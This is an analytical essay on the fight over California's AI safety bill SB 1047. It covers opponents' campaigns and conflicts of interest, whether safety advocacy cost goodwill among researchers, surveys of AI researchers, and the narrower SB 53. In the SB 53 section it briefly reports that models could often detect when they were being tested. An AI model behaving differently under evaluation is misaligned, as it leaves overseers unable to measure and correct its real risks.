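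Lovely called it false that a "kill switch" would devastate open source. Brookings was more sympathetic to the critics on the shutdown duty. By August the bill exempted copies and derivatives outside the developer's control, but another clause still required a shutdown capability for "a covered model" without that qualification. Li's mistake was understandable, since the legislature fixed the clause only in the final amendments.

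Brookings checked only the opponents' claims, so it missed Wiener's own error about when the Attorney General could sue. It did find that one of the false claims had spread to academics. Researchers at Caltech objected that nobody could guarantee a model's safety, although the bill then said explicitly that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

### How members of Congress used Li's article

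The campaign's most useful ally was probably Fei-Fei Li. Her article appeared in *Fortune* on 6 August, and the next day the Chamber of Commerce promoted it to its readers in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. The same day, Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat and the senior member of her party on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener. In the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published, she predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they faced liability for misuse.

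On 15 August Lofgren and seven other Californian Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill. They said it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products", Roll Call (2024) reported. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill the next day. Both the letter and Pelosi's statement cited Li prominently, and Pelosi said she was "viewed as California's top AI academic". OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the eight members in its own letter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and her colleague Ro Khanna. Several judgements that looked independent were therefore based on a single magazine article.

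House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the latest amendments to the bill in a letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly on 19 August, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". This suggests they objected to more than the drafting.

Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, points out that neither *Fortune* nor the politicians mentioned Li's start-up, World Labs, which she had founded with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Goldman (2024), in *The 'godmother' of AI is getting into the startup game*, had already reported on the company in May, and a commenter on Marcus's blog linked to a 17 July report in The Verge that named its investors. By the end of September it had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

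Li should have disclosed this, because readers would have wanted to know that the bill's leading opponent was funding her company. She later answered the charge of a conflict of interest in a statement quoted in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). If start-up founders and academics had a conflict, she said, so did the leaders of Big Tech, who had "the biggest seat at the table". This is a reasonable defence of her place on Newsom's panel of experts, but it doesn't explain why she didn't disclose the funding in August. Her interest doesn't make her arguments wrong, and many researchers with no connection to the firm shared her worry about open models.

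Lovely also found that Lofgren, Khanna and Anna Eshoo had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, their investors and other software firms whose trade groups opposed the bill, counting donations from employees. Pelosi's household owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These figures are weaker evidence of financial influence than they seem. The three members represented parts of Silicon Valley, so employees of these firms were their constituents, and a state law on safety protocols would hardly have affected Nvidia's share price.

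### Money and interests behind the bill

Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Lovely had named as a good-faith critic, asked similar questions about the bill's supporters. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, he wrote that CAIS had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy lists grants to CAIS totaling about $12.5 million. Ball also wrote that CAIS and its director, Dan Hendrycks, had drafted the bill "in all but name".

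Helping to write a bill is part of a sponsor's role, so this was not improper. Open Philanthropy also did not stand to profit from the bill, whereas an investor in AI companies might profit from its defeat. But its money helped determine who took part in discussions of the bill. Ball argued that lawmakers in Sacramento heard from one school of thought about AI, whereas the US Senate had invited more than 150 people with varied views to its forums in 2023. Wiener disputed this, saying his team had held hundreds of conversations, including with academics and open-source advocates. He said he had asked Y Combinator for comments in 2023 and was still waiting for detailed ones in July 2024.

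Ball also mentions that Open Philanthropy gave money to a housing group that had sponsored one of Wiener's earlier bills. This shows that Open Philanthropy and Wiener had an ally in common, but it is weak evidence about why he wrote SB 1047.

The charge against Hendrycks is more serious. While working on the bill, he co-founded a safety start-up that might have sold compliance services to the companies the bill covered. Hendrycks announced that he would give up his stake after Pirate Wires, which also published Ball's article, reported this. One of the bill's supporters, quoted on Astral Codex Ten, said the equity he gave away was worth about $20 million and blamed "trolls" for raising the issue. Several readers objected that the conflict was real and that he had acted only after journalists found it.

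The readers had a point. Hendrycks's company could have gained customers directly from the law, whereas Li's would have been affected only if it trained an extremely expensive model or wanted to build on one. But Hendrycks gave up his stake, while Li kept hers. Hendrycks also advised xAI and, by his own account, spoke to Musk about the bill a few days before Musk endorsed it.

### Ngo's argument about open source

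Lovely's account leaves out what safety advocates had done before the campaign began. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) argued on 16 July that the AI safety community was "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tended to act in ways that increased its own power, whatever its members' motives. OpenAI came out against SB 1047 the following month, but Ngo said the post was personal and the company had not reviewed it.

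In the discussion under the post, Ngo applied this to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. He claimed that safety advocates' hostility to open source was a significant reason, and perhaps the biggest one, why e/acc had grown from scattered anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force. People form a movement more easily when they have an enemy. He mentioned flags on which e/acc supporters dared the authorities to come and take their processors, and libertarians he knew who disliked the movement's memes but had moved towards it because they shared its opposition to SB 1047.

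When another commenter asked for more evidence, Ngo conceded that he had none that others could check. He was relying on impressions from being one of the few people with friends on both sides. The example of the flags doesn't fit his claim very well either, because they were a reaction to controls on computing hardware, which somebody could resent without having any opinion about open weights.

The commenter thought organised opposition would have formed anyway, because people who want the fastest possible progress will fight any rule that slows it, and any specific proposal gives them something to rally against. Ngo replied that having a motive is different from being organised, since Silicon Valley had quarrelled with Democrats for years before it organised against them.

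That answer is fair for e/acc, but it explains less about the investors, who had money at stake regardless of the arguments about open source. Andreessen Horowitz lobbied President Biden in November 2023, just after he signed an executive order that required reports but not licences. The firm's letter said the "black box" nature of AI models had been "resolved", a claim Casado later retracted. The firm has also continued its political spending. Longterm Wiki's *a16z-backed super PAC targeting Alex Bores over NY AI safety bill* summarises a report that a campaign fund backed by the firm opposed a New York legislator because he had sponsored a safety bill.

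There is better evidence for Ngo's view than he gave, because opponents of SB 1047 used the older proposals against the bill. Ball cited Gladstone AI's suggestion of criminal penalties and the Center for AI Safety's 10²³ FLOP threshold, which he dated to 2024 instead of 2023. Air Street cited 1a3orn's post as proof that safety groups promise to affect only a few models while hoping to stop many. Both treated these proposals as a reason to distrust a bill whose threshold was a thousand times higher. They had other objections and would probably have opposed the bill anyway, but the proposals made it easier for them to persuade open-source developers.

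Ngo therefore advised advocates to design a proposal so that it fails in perhaps 20 per cent of the scenarios they fear, because trying to cover the last 20 per cent provokes disproportionate opposition. In particular, he thought anyone who expects the main danger to come from big laboratories or governments should mostly ignore open source. He expected wide support for regulating the laboratories within a few years, unless advocates turned the issue into a referendum on open models.

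For SB 1047, following Ngo's advice would have meant exempting published weights altogether. Many academics would have had much less to complain about, and the bill would still have covered OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But as another commenter pointed out, the largest supplier of open weights was Meta. An exemption would have let one of the richest developers avoid the law by publishing its models, including any that turned out to be dangerous. The advice is therefore riskier than it seems, and whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely an open model is to cause a catastrophe.

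### Who objected before the campaign

The date of an objection can rule out some explanations for it, though it can't establish the person's motives. For example, a researcher who objected in 2023 was not repeating a slogan that originated in the summer of 2024.

| Date | Researchers and open-source groups | Investors, companies and trade groups |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2023 | Narayanan and Kapoor, then Howard, oppose licences | |
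| October and November 2023 | Mozilla hosts the joint statement on openness | Andreessen Horowitz writes to Biden |
| April 2024 | Answer.AI, Howard's company, publishes an analysis of SB 1047 | |
| May 2024 | AI Alliance opposes the bill, with universities among its members | AI Alliance opposes the bill, with Meta and IBM among its members |
| By 1 July 2024 | | Y Combinator's letter and stopsb1047.com |
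| By 15 July 2024 | Ng, Li and LeCun are publicly opposed | |
| August 2024 | Li's article, University of California statement, Mozilla's letter to Wiener | Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener, Chamber of Commerce poll |
| September 2024 | Berkeley professors head the veto letter | Chamber of Commerce veto request |

Howard's objections came before the investors' campaign took off. Answer.AI's analysis is dated 29 April, about two months earlier, and From the New World, a newsletter opposed to the bill, included it in a reading list. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to licensing almost a year before that. The researchers may even have influenced the investors. In August 2024 Andreessen Horowitz complained that regulation normally begins when a product reaches consumers, which is close to what Howard had written in July 2023.

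LeCun had also been consistent since 2023, but he worked for Meta throughout. Ng had spoken as a sceptic at the Senate's forums, which began in autumn 2023. Li's case is harder to judge because the dates could fit either independent opposition or industry influence. Fortune listed her among the bill's critics by 15 July, three weeks before her article, but by then the campaign had started and she had founded her company.

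Much of the later opposition is impossible to separate from the campaign. The September veto letter shared a sentence with Andreessen Horowitz's earlier letter, and the Caltech researchers repeated the mistake about certainty. The researchers might have made that mistake independently, since the bill was long and kept changing, but the campaign had already been spreading the same claim for weeks.

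Some of the researchers also had business interests in AI. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, two of the three Berkeley professors at the top of the veto letter, had co-founded Databricks, a company in the AI Alliance. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups. These interests don't prove that anyone was insincere, since a professor who believes in open software is quite likely to start a company based on it.

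The dates show that investors did not invent the researchers' objections. They are also a reason not to count every academic signature from August and September as a spontaneous reaction to the bill. The investors' main effect was probably on how many people heard those objections and how seriously politicians took them.

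## Whether the advocacy cost goodwill among researchers

Many researchers objected to SB 1047, some of them before the investors' campaign began, but they may not have thought any less of the safety advocates behind the bill afterwards.

The advocacy reduced goodwill only if some researchers who once had goodwill towards safety advocates lost it because of the policy work. That means they would have kept it if the advocates had stayed out of legislation or asked for something else.

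Other attitudes can look like lost goodwill from outside. A researcher may always have thought extinction from AI was far-fetched. Another may like the advocates' aims but dislike their bill, as Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face did. The economist Samuel Hammond opposed SB 1047 until the August amendments, then called it "a very reasonable bill", which suggests he had objected mostly to the wording.

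Some hostility also predates any licensing proposal. People in the field rolled their eyes at Shane Legg long before 2023, and researchers who study present-day harms such as bias were already quarrelling with people who worried about extinction. Other hostility was unrelated to regulation. Reason magazine named Sam Bankman-Fried among the rich backers of the AI safety movement. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. A professor who stopped trusting safety organisations in 2023 might have done so because of him.

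Many researchers probably had no opinion of safety advocates before SB 1047. According to Reason, academics had little need to deal with legislators until then, so the bill may have been how they first heard of the advocates. They might still have been willing to listen, and a bad first impression could have ended that. This would count as a loss of goodwill, but it would be hard to detect because nobody had recorded how willing they were beforehand.

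### Cullen O'Keefe on whether Howard was needlessly alienated

Safety advocates have argued among themselves about whether their advocacy cost them goodwill among researchers. In 2024 Richard Ngo warned that trying to control others tends to backfire. In March 2025 he posted the transcript of a talk, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. One reader, giving Jeremy Howard as an example, commented that safety advocates had failed to appreciate open-source developers' fears about concentrated power, and that this had caused "completely unnecessary polarisation".

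Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of "Frontier AI Regulation", the licensing paper that Howard had attacked, disagreed. Their exchange touched on three possible answers to the question of cost:

- Advocates lost goodwill and could have avoided it, by taking the fear of concentrated power more seriously or proposing narrower rules.
- Advocates lost goodwill, but that was the price of pursuing a policy they believed in.
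- There was little to lose, because the people who got angry had never been sympathetic.

O'Keefe mostly defended the view that advocacy can be worth the anger it provokes. "People being mad at you", he wrote, "is the price of trying to influence policy." He pointed out that the licensing paper had acknowledged each of Howard's main points, and that several of its authors had written elsewhere about the danger of AI concentrating power. He thought Howard had made the dispute more heated by associating the proposals with an "elite panic". Howard was angry, in O'Keefe's view, because he found licensing itself outrageous, and better manners would not have helped.

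He gave an example from a July 2023 webinar, where the paper's authors asked Howard whether he would still want to publish an AI system if it turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote. As O'Keefe remembered it, Howard answered that AI is not like an atom bomb. O'Keefe thought this was a reasonable belief but a poor answer, because it didn't address what should happen if the belief was wrong.

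O'Keefe also argued that policy researchers would write worse papers if they tried to avoid making enemies, because they would have to hedge everything and hide which policy they thought was best. He preferred that they make their full case politely, let people like Howard respond, and then revise it. He said he often cited Howard's essay for this reason, and conceded that the paper should have said more about centralisation.

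The reader replied that Howard represented a wider group. Howard's main concern was the concentration of power, so an acknowledgement on page 31 was not enough. The reader accepted that some open-source supporters would be angry whatever anyone wrote, but argued that nothing had fixed in advance how many people got angry, how angry they got, or whether advocates could have found other allies. The reader also doubted that investors and accelerationists were solely to blame for the fight over SB 1047.

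O'Keefe is probably right about Howard, whose essay objects to licensing even if it works exactly as intended. But O'Keefe's explanation doesn't show that there was no goodwill to lose. Relations were fairly good when the essay appeared, since Howard and the paper's authors had commented on each other's work. If a licensing proposal made Howard angry, advocacy lost some goodwill, and he and O'Keefe disagree only about whether that loss was necessary.

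Candour is a better defence of a research paper than of a lobbying campaign, because scholars should say what they think is true, while campaigners choose which provisions are worth a fight. The Center for AI Safety's proposed threshold of 10²³ FLOP is a good example of avoidable offence. The center seems to have covered existing open models by mistake, so it could have proposed a higher number without hiding a sincere belief. The tone of the licensing paper is a much weaker example.

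Neither of them gave evidence that Howard's views had changed. The reader suggested that they might have hardened between July and November 2023, and O'Keefe replied that all the opinions they were discussing dated from July. Only the reader reported a change of attitude, having gone back to the webinar recording and found Howard much more persuasive than they had in 2023.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks advocates should have been blunter. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls advising the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit that AI could cause human extinction, but they weren't. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. He argued that people who really expected everyone to die would not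 ask companies for annual reports, so politicians took the bill for an attempt by big companies to keep out competitors.

Soares admitted that each of them had read the same events as support for what he already believed. They were discussing politicians, but the same problem arises with researchers. A professor who distrusts safety advocates may think they asked for too much, or may suspect, as the investment firm Air Street did, that they wanted more than they admitted. Milder proposals would reassure a professor who thought the advocates asked for too much, but might do nothing to ease the suspicion that they wanted more.

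### What surprised the bill's sponsors

SB 1047's backers did not expect the reaction they got. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," Wiener told Goldman in July 2024. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, said he hadn't expected such a massive counter-offensive because his group tried to focus on "super-reasonable issues".

Reason, which opposed the bill, took Wiener's remark as a response to a backlash from academics as well as industry. Wiener was probably thinking mainly of investors, since he made the remark a few days after publishing his reply to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. He compared the fight to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. He also spoke of a division he had failed to appreciate, which suggests that the division existed before his bill.

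The sponsors' surprise shows that they had misjudged their opponents. Either the bill had made some people hostile, or they had been hostile all along and the sponsors didn't know it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was less surprised by investors' opposition. Goldman quotes him as telling Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably have opposed the bill "irrespective of its content". That may well be true of people with money in AI companies, but it would be a mistake to assume the same of professors who worried about losing access to open models.

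### Researchers who might have changed their minds

No well-known researcher appears to have said publicly that they stopped using the Center for AI Safety's cluster because of the threshold it proposed. A statement like this would be the most direct evidence that the advocacy lost goodwill among researchers.

Andrew Ng comes fairly close to describing an exchange that went badly. He told Goldman that he had given Wiener feedback, but that Wiener "didn't say much during our call". Ng was already a sceptic, though. In a Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch, he attributed warnings of extinction partly to the incentives of those who gave them, such as companies that wanted governments to burden their open-weight competitors. He said he had also warned about exaggerated fears of AI in the previous year's Halloween issue. Ng showed a lack of goodwill by questioning people's motives as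 well as their arguments, but this isn't evidence that he once had more.

The other prominent critics are no better as examples of lost goodwill. Howard objected to licensing as soon as he read the paper, and Yann LeCun had declined to sign the extinction statement in May 2023. Fei-Fei Li attacked the bill without describing any earlier sympathy for its sponsors. Ngo described libertarians moving towards effective accelerationism, which is the right kind of example, but his account was second-hand and he didn't say that they were researchers.

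The absence of public accounts of lost goodwill is only weak evidence that none was lost. A professor who comes to dislike an organisation usually ignores its next invitation without writing about why. People who argue in public tend to have strong views, so they are the least likely to have been undecided in 2023.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach people who never write essays. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine learning researchers about the future of AI since 2016. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts ran another in December 2024, about ten weeks after Newsom's veto, but did not publish the results until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

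A team at University College London ran a survey in the summer of 2024, at the height of the fight over SB 1047, and published the first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reported a much smaller survey about safety research. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covered government regulation, but only of AI systems that might have experiences.

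| Survey | When researchers answered | Answers | Question closest to goodwill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | Should safety research have a higher priority? | About 70% said yes |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | December 2024 | 1,580 | How likely is human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power? | Median 10%, up from 5% in 2023 |
| University College London | Summer 2024 | Over 4,000 | "What worries you most about AI?" | Worries quite different from the headlines about extinction |
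| Field | After June 2024 | 111 | Does safety work often slow progress and waste time? | 17% agreed |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | Published June 2025 | 253 on this question | Should governments regulate such systems now? | Average −0.09 on a scale from −2 to 2 |

None of these surveys asked researchers what they thought of safety advocates, but the AI Impacts results count against the claim that the campaign for SB 1047 discredited the whole idea of catastrophic risk. The median estimate of the chance of the worst outcomes doubled between the two rounds. In December 2024, 51 per cent of respondents put that chance at 10 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or higher.

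But researchers could have become more concerned about extinction without feeling goodwill toward the advocates. AI was also improving quickly, which could have raised their concern. Over the same period, the date by which researchers expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. Their concern might have risen even more without the fight over the bill.

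The low response rate is a more serious problem. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 90 per cent didn't answer. According to Portfolio, 2,052 replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of those replies after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thought staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less, but that matters little here because the question is mostly about academics.

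A loss of goodwill could look like a rise in concern in AI Impacts' surveys. AI Impacts has long had ties to people who worry about extinction, so a researcher who had turned against them might well ignore its emails. Suppose 100 researchers would have answered in 2023, and the 20 least worried about extinction then became annoyed enough with safety advocates to ignore the next survey. The median respondent would be roughly the 60th least worried of the original 100 instead of the 50th, so the median estimate would go up although nobody had become more worried.

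People also ignore surveys for ordinary reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she received an invitation from AI Impacts but did not take part, because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). She suspected that those who answer are more junior or more eager to be heard. If so, the surveys may miss many of the senior people whom the Center for AI Safety most wanted to reach.

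The University College London team had the best timing and the largest sample. It also asked an open question, which avoided prompting respondents to think of extinction. Karanam, a member of the team, described the answers as "a very different story" from the headlines, which had suggested that many computer scientists were fixated on a long-term existential threat. In a later paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complained that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats.

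These findings give some support to the view that safety advocates had little goodwill to lose. If most researchers worry mainly about things other than extinction, a group that campaigns about extinction starts with limited appeal. But a researcher who worries most about disinformation may still be happy to attend a workshop on making models more reliable. The survey also covered more than 90 countries, so many respondents had probably never heard of a Californian bill.

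In its first report, quoted by Tech Brew (2025), the team made a sharper complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out the range of views among researchers. It said that some of these people led AI companies and others were evangelists or self-proclaimed experts. This is the team's own judgement, not something researchers said in the survey, and it applies to AI companies at least as much as to safety groups. Academics in the survey were even more likely than the British public to say that companies should train models only with creators' explicit permission, so they were evidently not against all restrictions on AI developers.

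Field came closest to asking about goodwill. While 43 per cent of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. At least about a quarter of respondents therefore thought the risks overstated without considering safety work a waste of time. Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on a five-point scale about whether the risks are overstated, but by only 0.15 points about whether safety work wastes time. This comparison is rough, because the percentages imply that only about eight safety researchers took part, but it suggests that scepticism about the risk is separate from hostility to the work.

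One of the texts that Field gave people to read came out in June 2024, so respondents answered after the argument over SB 1047 had begun. But Field asked nothing about regulation or open weights. A machine learning professor who reads "safety work" probably thinks of technical research, which she could value while resenting the lobbying. The sample was also small and unusual. About 10 per cent of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship programme that paid for the study.

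The respondents knew little about safety research, which may be the most useful result. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek things like self-preservation, and it is basic to the case for worrying about extinction. A third said the same of the alignment problem. People who don't know the main concepts are unlikely to know which organisation proposed which compute threshold in a submission to a federal agency. The angriest developers on X did know, but the typical conference author may not have been following closely enough to lose goodwill towards the advocates.

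In the last survey in the table, researchers were almost exactly neutral on average about whether governments should now regulate AI with subjective experience, while the public was in favour (0.81). Yet researchers clearly wanted developers to adopt safeguards now (0.79) and firmly rejected having no regulation ever (−1.17). Many researchers may therefore prefer precautions to legislation without being hostile to the people who want both, and the same pattern might apply to SB 1047. But conscious AI is a very different subject from biological weapons, and no law on it threatened anyone's access to open models.

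More recent evidence suggests that the dispute over regulation has not stopped researchers from worrying about AI risk. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Some worked at Meta, Stanford and Berkeley, where several of the best-known critics of SB 1047 were based. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

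The interviewers listed a training programme for AI safety researchers as their affiliation, so the interviewees were willing to give safety researchers their time a year after the veto. Nobody knows how many others would have refused. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Their agreement with safety advocates could easily reflect how AI systems had changed by then. It doesn't show whether the researchers had ever resented the advocates over SB 1047 or, if they had, whether they still did.

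### Participation and joint work

Researchers' behavior may be more informative than their survey answers. The Center for AI Safety's computing cluster gained users and supported more papers during 2024, so there is no sign of a boycott. But papers appear months after the experiments, and researchers have reason to use free processors even if they dislike the center's politics. A cluster with a waiting list could also stay full even if many researchers stopped applying.

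Social events are a better test in principle because attendance is voluntary. The center reported lower attendance at its conference socials in 2024 than in 2023, but one of the 2023 events was at NeurIPS and one of the 2024 events was at ICLR, a smaller conference. The 2024 figures also combine the months before and after the fight over SB 1047. A useful comparison would need several years of attendance at the same conference, adjusted for its size.

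Academics' public support for SB 1047 is evidence that the advocacy attracted some of them. Some who signed the September letter in favour of the bill may have felt closer to safety advocates afterwards, which would offset goodwill lost elsewhere. Others had been sympathetic for years. The letter doesn't show how many people became more or less sympathetic.

Soares says that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked well-known people to endorse their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of those who worked in AI declined to comment, while five of the seven national security professionals they approached gave strong praise. AI researchers had many reasons to refuse, including the book's title, so the refusals are stronger evidence that few wanted to be associated with the most pessimistic view than that attitudes had changed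 since 2023.

Papers written jointly by researchers on both sides are a more encouraging sign, because people choose their co-authors. Dawn Song, who signed the extinction statement, co-wrote both the *Science* paper on extreme risks and the paper on marginal risk. In 2024 she also wrote a proposal with Li, Ion Stoica, Arvind Narayanan and others. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* calls for a better scientific understanding of AI risks, more transparency from developers, ways to detect harm after release, better defences, and a less fragmented AI research community.

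Li and Stoica opposed SB 1047 and Narayanan opposed licences, but all three were willing to work on AI risk with someone who had publicly called reducing extinction risk a global priority. Stoica objected to the bill partly on safety grounds, and Reason quotes him as saying it would result in "a more dangerous, less safe world".

The proposal is good evidence that the argument over SB 1047 did not stop researchers on opposing sides from cooperating. It is weaker evidence about their willingness to work with advocacy groups, because Stoica was working with Song, an academic colleague at Berkeley, rather than with a lobbying organisation.

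Song also sat on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which set out areas of broad agreement on what safety researchers should study. Dozens of researchers from universities and AI developers contributed, but seven of the 14 committee members, including Song, Bengio and Russell, had co-written the *Science* paper, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was another member. Howard, Ng, Li, LeCun and Stoica were not on the committee. The document shows that safety advocates could still work with prominent scientists in 2026, but most of those scientists had never been likely to withdraw their support.

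### A study that could settle the question

An easy first step would be to compare the public lists of people who signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and the veto letter in September 2024. Anyone on both lists would be worth interviewing about whether their attitude to the advocates had changed. Signing both wouldn't prove a loss of goodwill, since a person can fear extinction and still dislike a bill.

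The Center for AI Safety could do more with its records of who entered its competitions, attended its events and applied for computing time. An independent researcher could use them to check how many of the 2022 participants came back in 2023, and how many of the 2023 participants came back in 2025. The important comparison would be between people whose papers depend on open-weight models and those whose papers don't. Both groups experienced the collapse of FTX and the same progress in AI, but the first had more to fear from restrictions on open weights.

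Suppose the share who came back fell from 40 to 25 per cent among researchers who depend on open weights, and from 40 to 35 per cent among the others. The dispute over open models would be the obvious explanation for the 10-point difference between the two declines. Interviewers, preferably with no connection to the center, could then test that explanation by talking to people who had left.

An experiment could measure the effect of policy work more directly. The organisers of a real safety workshop could invite conference authors, randomly assigning each invitation one of three true descriptions of the host. The first would call it a research non-profit. The second would add that its sister organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, and the third would instead mention support for a much narrower law. The organisers would count non-replies as refusals, so a low response rate would no longer spoil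 the result.

The sample would have to be large but feasible. If 10 per cent of people normally accepted, and mentioning SB 1047 reduced this to 8 per cent, the organisers would need to send about 3,200 invitations of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The total for all three kinds would be about 9,600, less than half the number that AI Impacts sent in 2024.

| Position | Past participants who depend on open weights | Invitations |
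|---|---|---|
| The cost was real and avoidable | They left more often than others | Mentioning SB 1047 reduces acceptances, but mentioning the narrower law does not |
| The cost was real, but the price of pursuing policy | They left more often than others | Mentioning either law reduces acceptances |
| There was little to lose | They left no more often than others | Mentioning either law makes little difference to past participants |

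The experiment would measure the host's reputation now, not in 2024, and some people may have forgotten SB 1047 or changed their minds since. Others already know about the host's connection to the bill and would react to it whichever invitation they received, which would make the measured effect too small. The center's records don't have these problems, but they cover only people who had already made contact with it. Only the experiment would include researchers whose first impression of safety advocates came from the bill.

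## Whether narrower laws met less opposition

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author. It kept the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but dropped most of the duties that open-source developers had complained about. If the design of SB 1047 caused much of the backlash, SB 53 should have met less opposition.

It did meet less, but several other things had changed by then, including the way California consulted researchers.

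### The California working group

Newsom had asked three people to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their group published its final report on 17 June 2025.

People from both sides of the SB 1047 dispute worked on the report. Joseph Gonzalez, who had written that the bill would kill open-source model development, and Dawn Song, who had signed the extinction statement, were senior advisors. Rishi Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had co-written the paper on marginal risk. Ion Stoica, Arvind Narayanan, Yoshua Bengio, Lawrence Lessig and Markus Anderljung reviewed the draft. Reviewing it didn't commit them to its conclusions, but hardly any of the critics had been involved in SB 1047 at a comparable stage.

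*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill. Under the motto "trust but verify", it called for companies to publish more about how they test and secure their models, and for outsiders to be able to check those claims. It also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and thresholds that officials could revise or replace.

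The report advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had urged. But it rejected the idea that governments should wait for a catastrophe before acting on the evidence, pointing out that people don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do enormous harm. This reasoning counters the objection from University of California researchers that the benefits of SB 1047 were hypothetical.

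Bommasani and colleagues also thought the danger had grown since the veto, and even since their March draft. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Models could often detect when they were being tested, so tests might understate the harm the models could do. Li's article against SB 1047 had proposed no way to prevent mass casualties, so her name on this report is striking, though it doesn't show that she had changed her mind about the bill.

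### What SB 53 requires

Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes the law as adopting the report's key elements. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides developers into two groups.

Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report when releasing the model, with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions on them. Frontier developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

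A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it. For each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

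Only these large developers face the law's civil penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, far less than SB 1047 would have allowed.

SB 53 is much less restrictive of open weights than SB 1047 was. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. Jeremy Howard had complained that SB 1047 left the word undefined. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes weights has the same reporting duties as one that sells access. The law doesn't require either of them to prevent misuse of modified copies or to be able to shut a model down. Its security provision covers only "unreleased model weights", so publishing weights does not breach it.

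A university lab that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model has no duties either, because it counts as a frontier developer only if it uses enough compute itself. A few thousand dollars of fine-tuning would fall far below that threshold.

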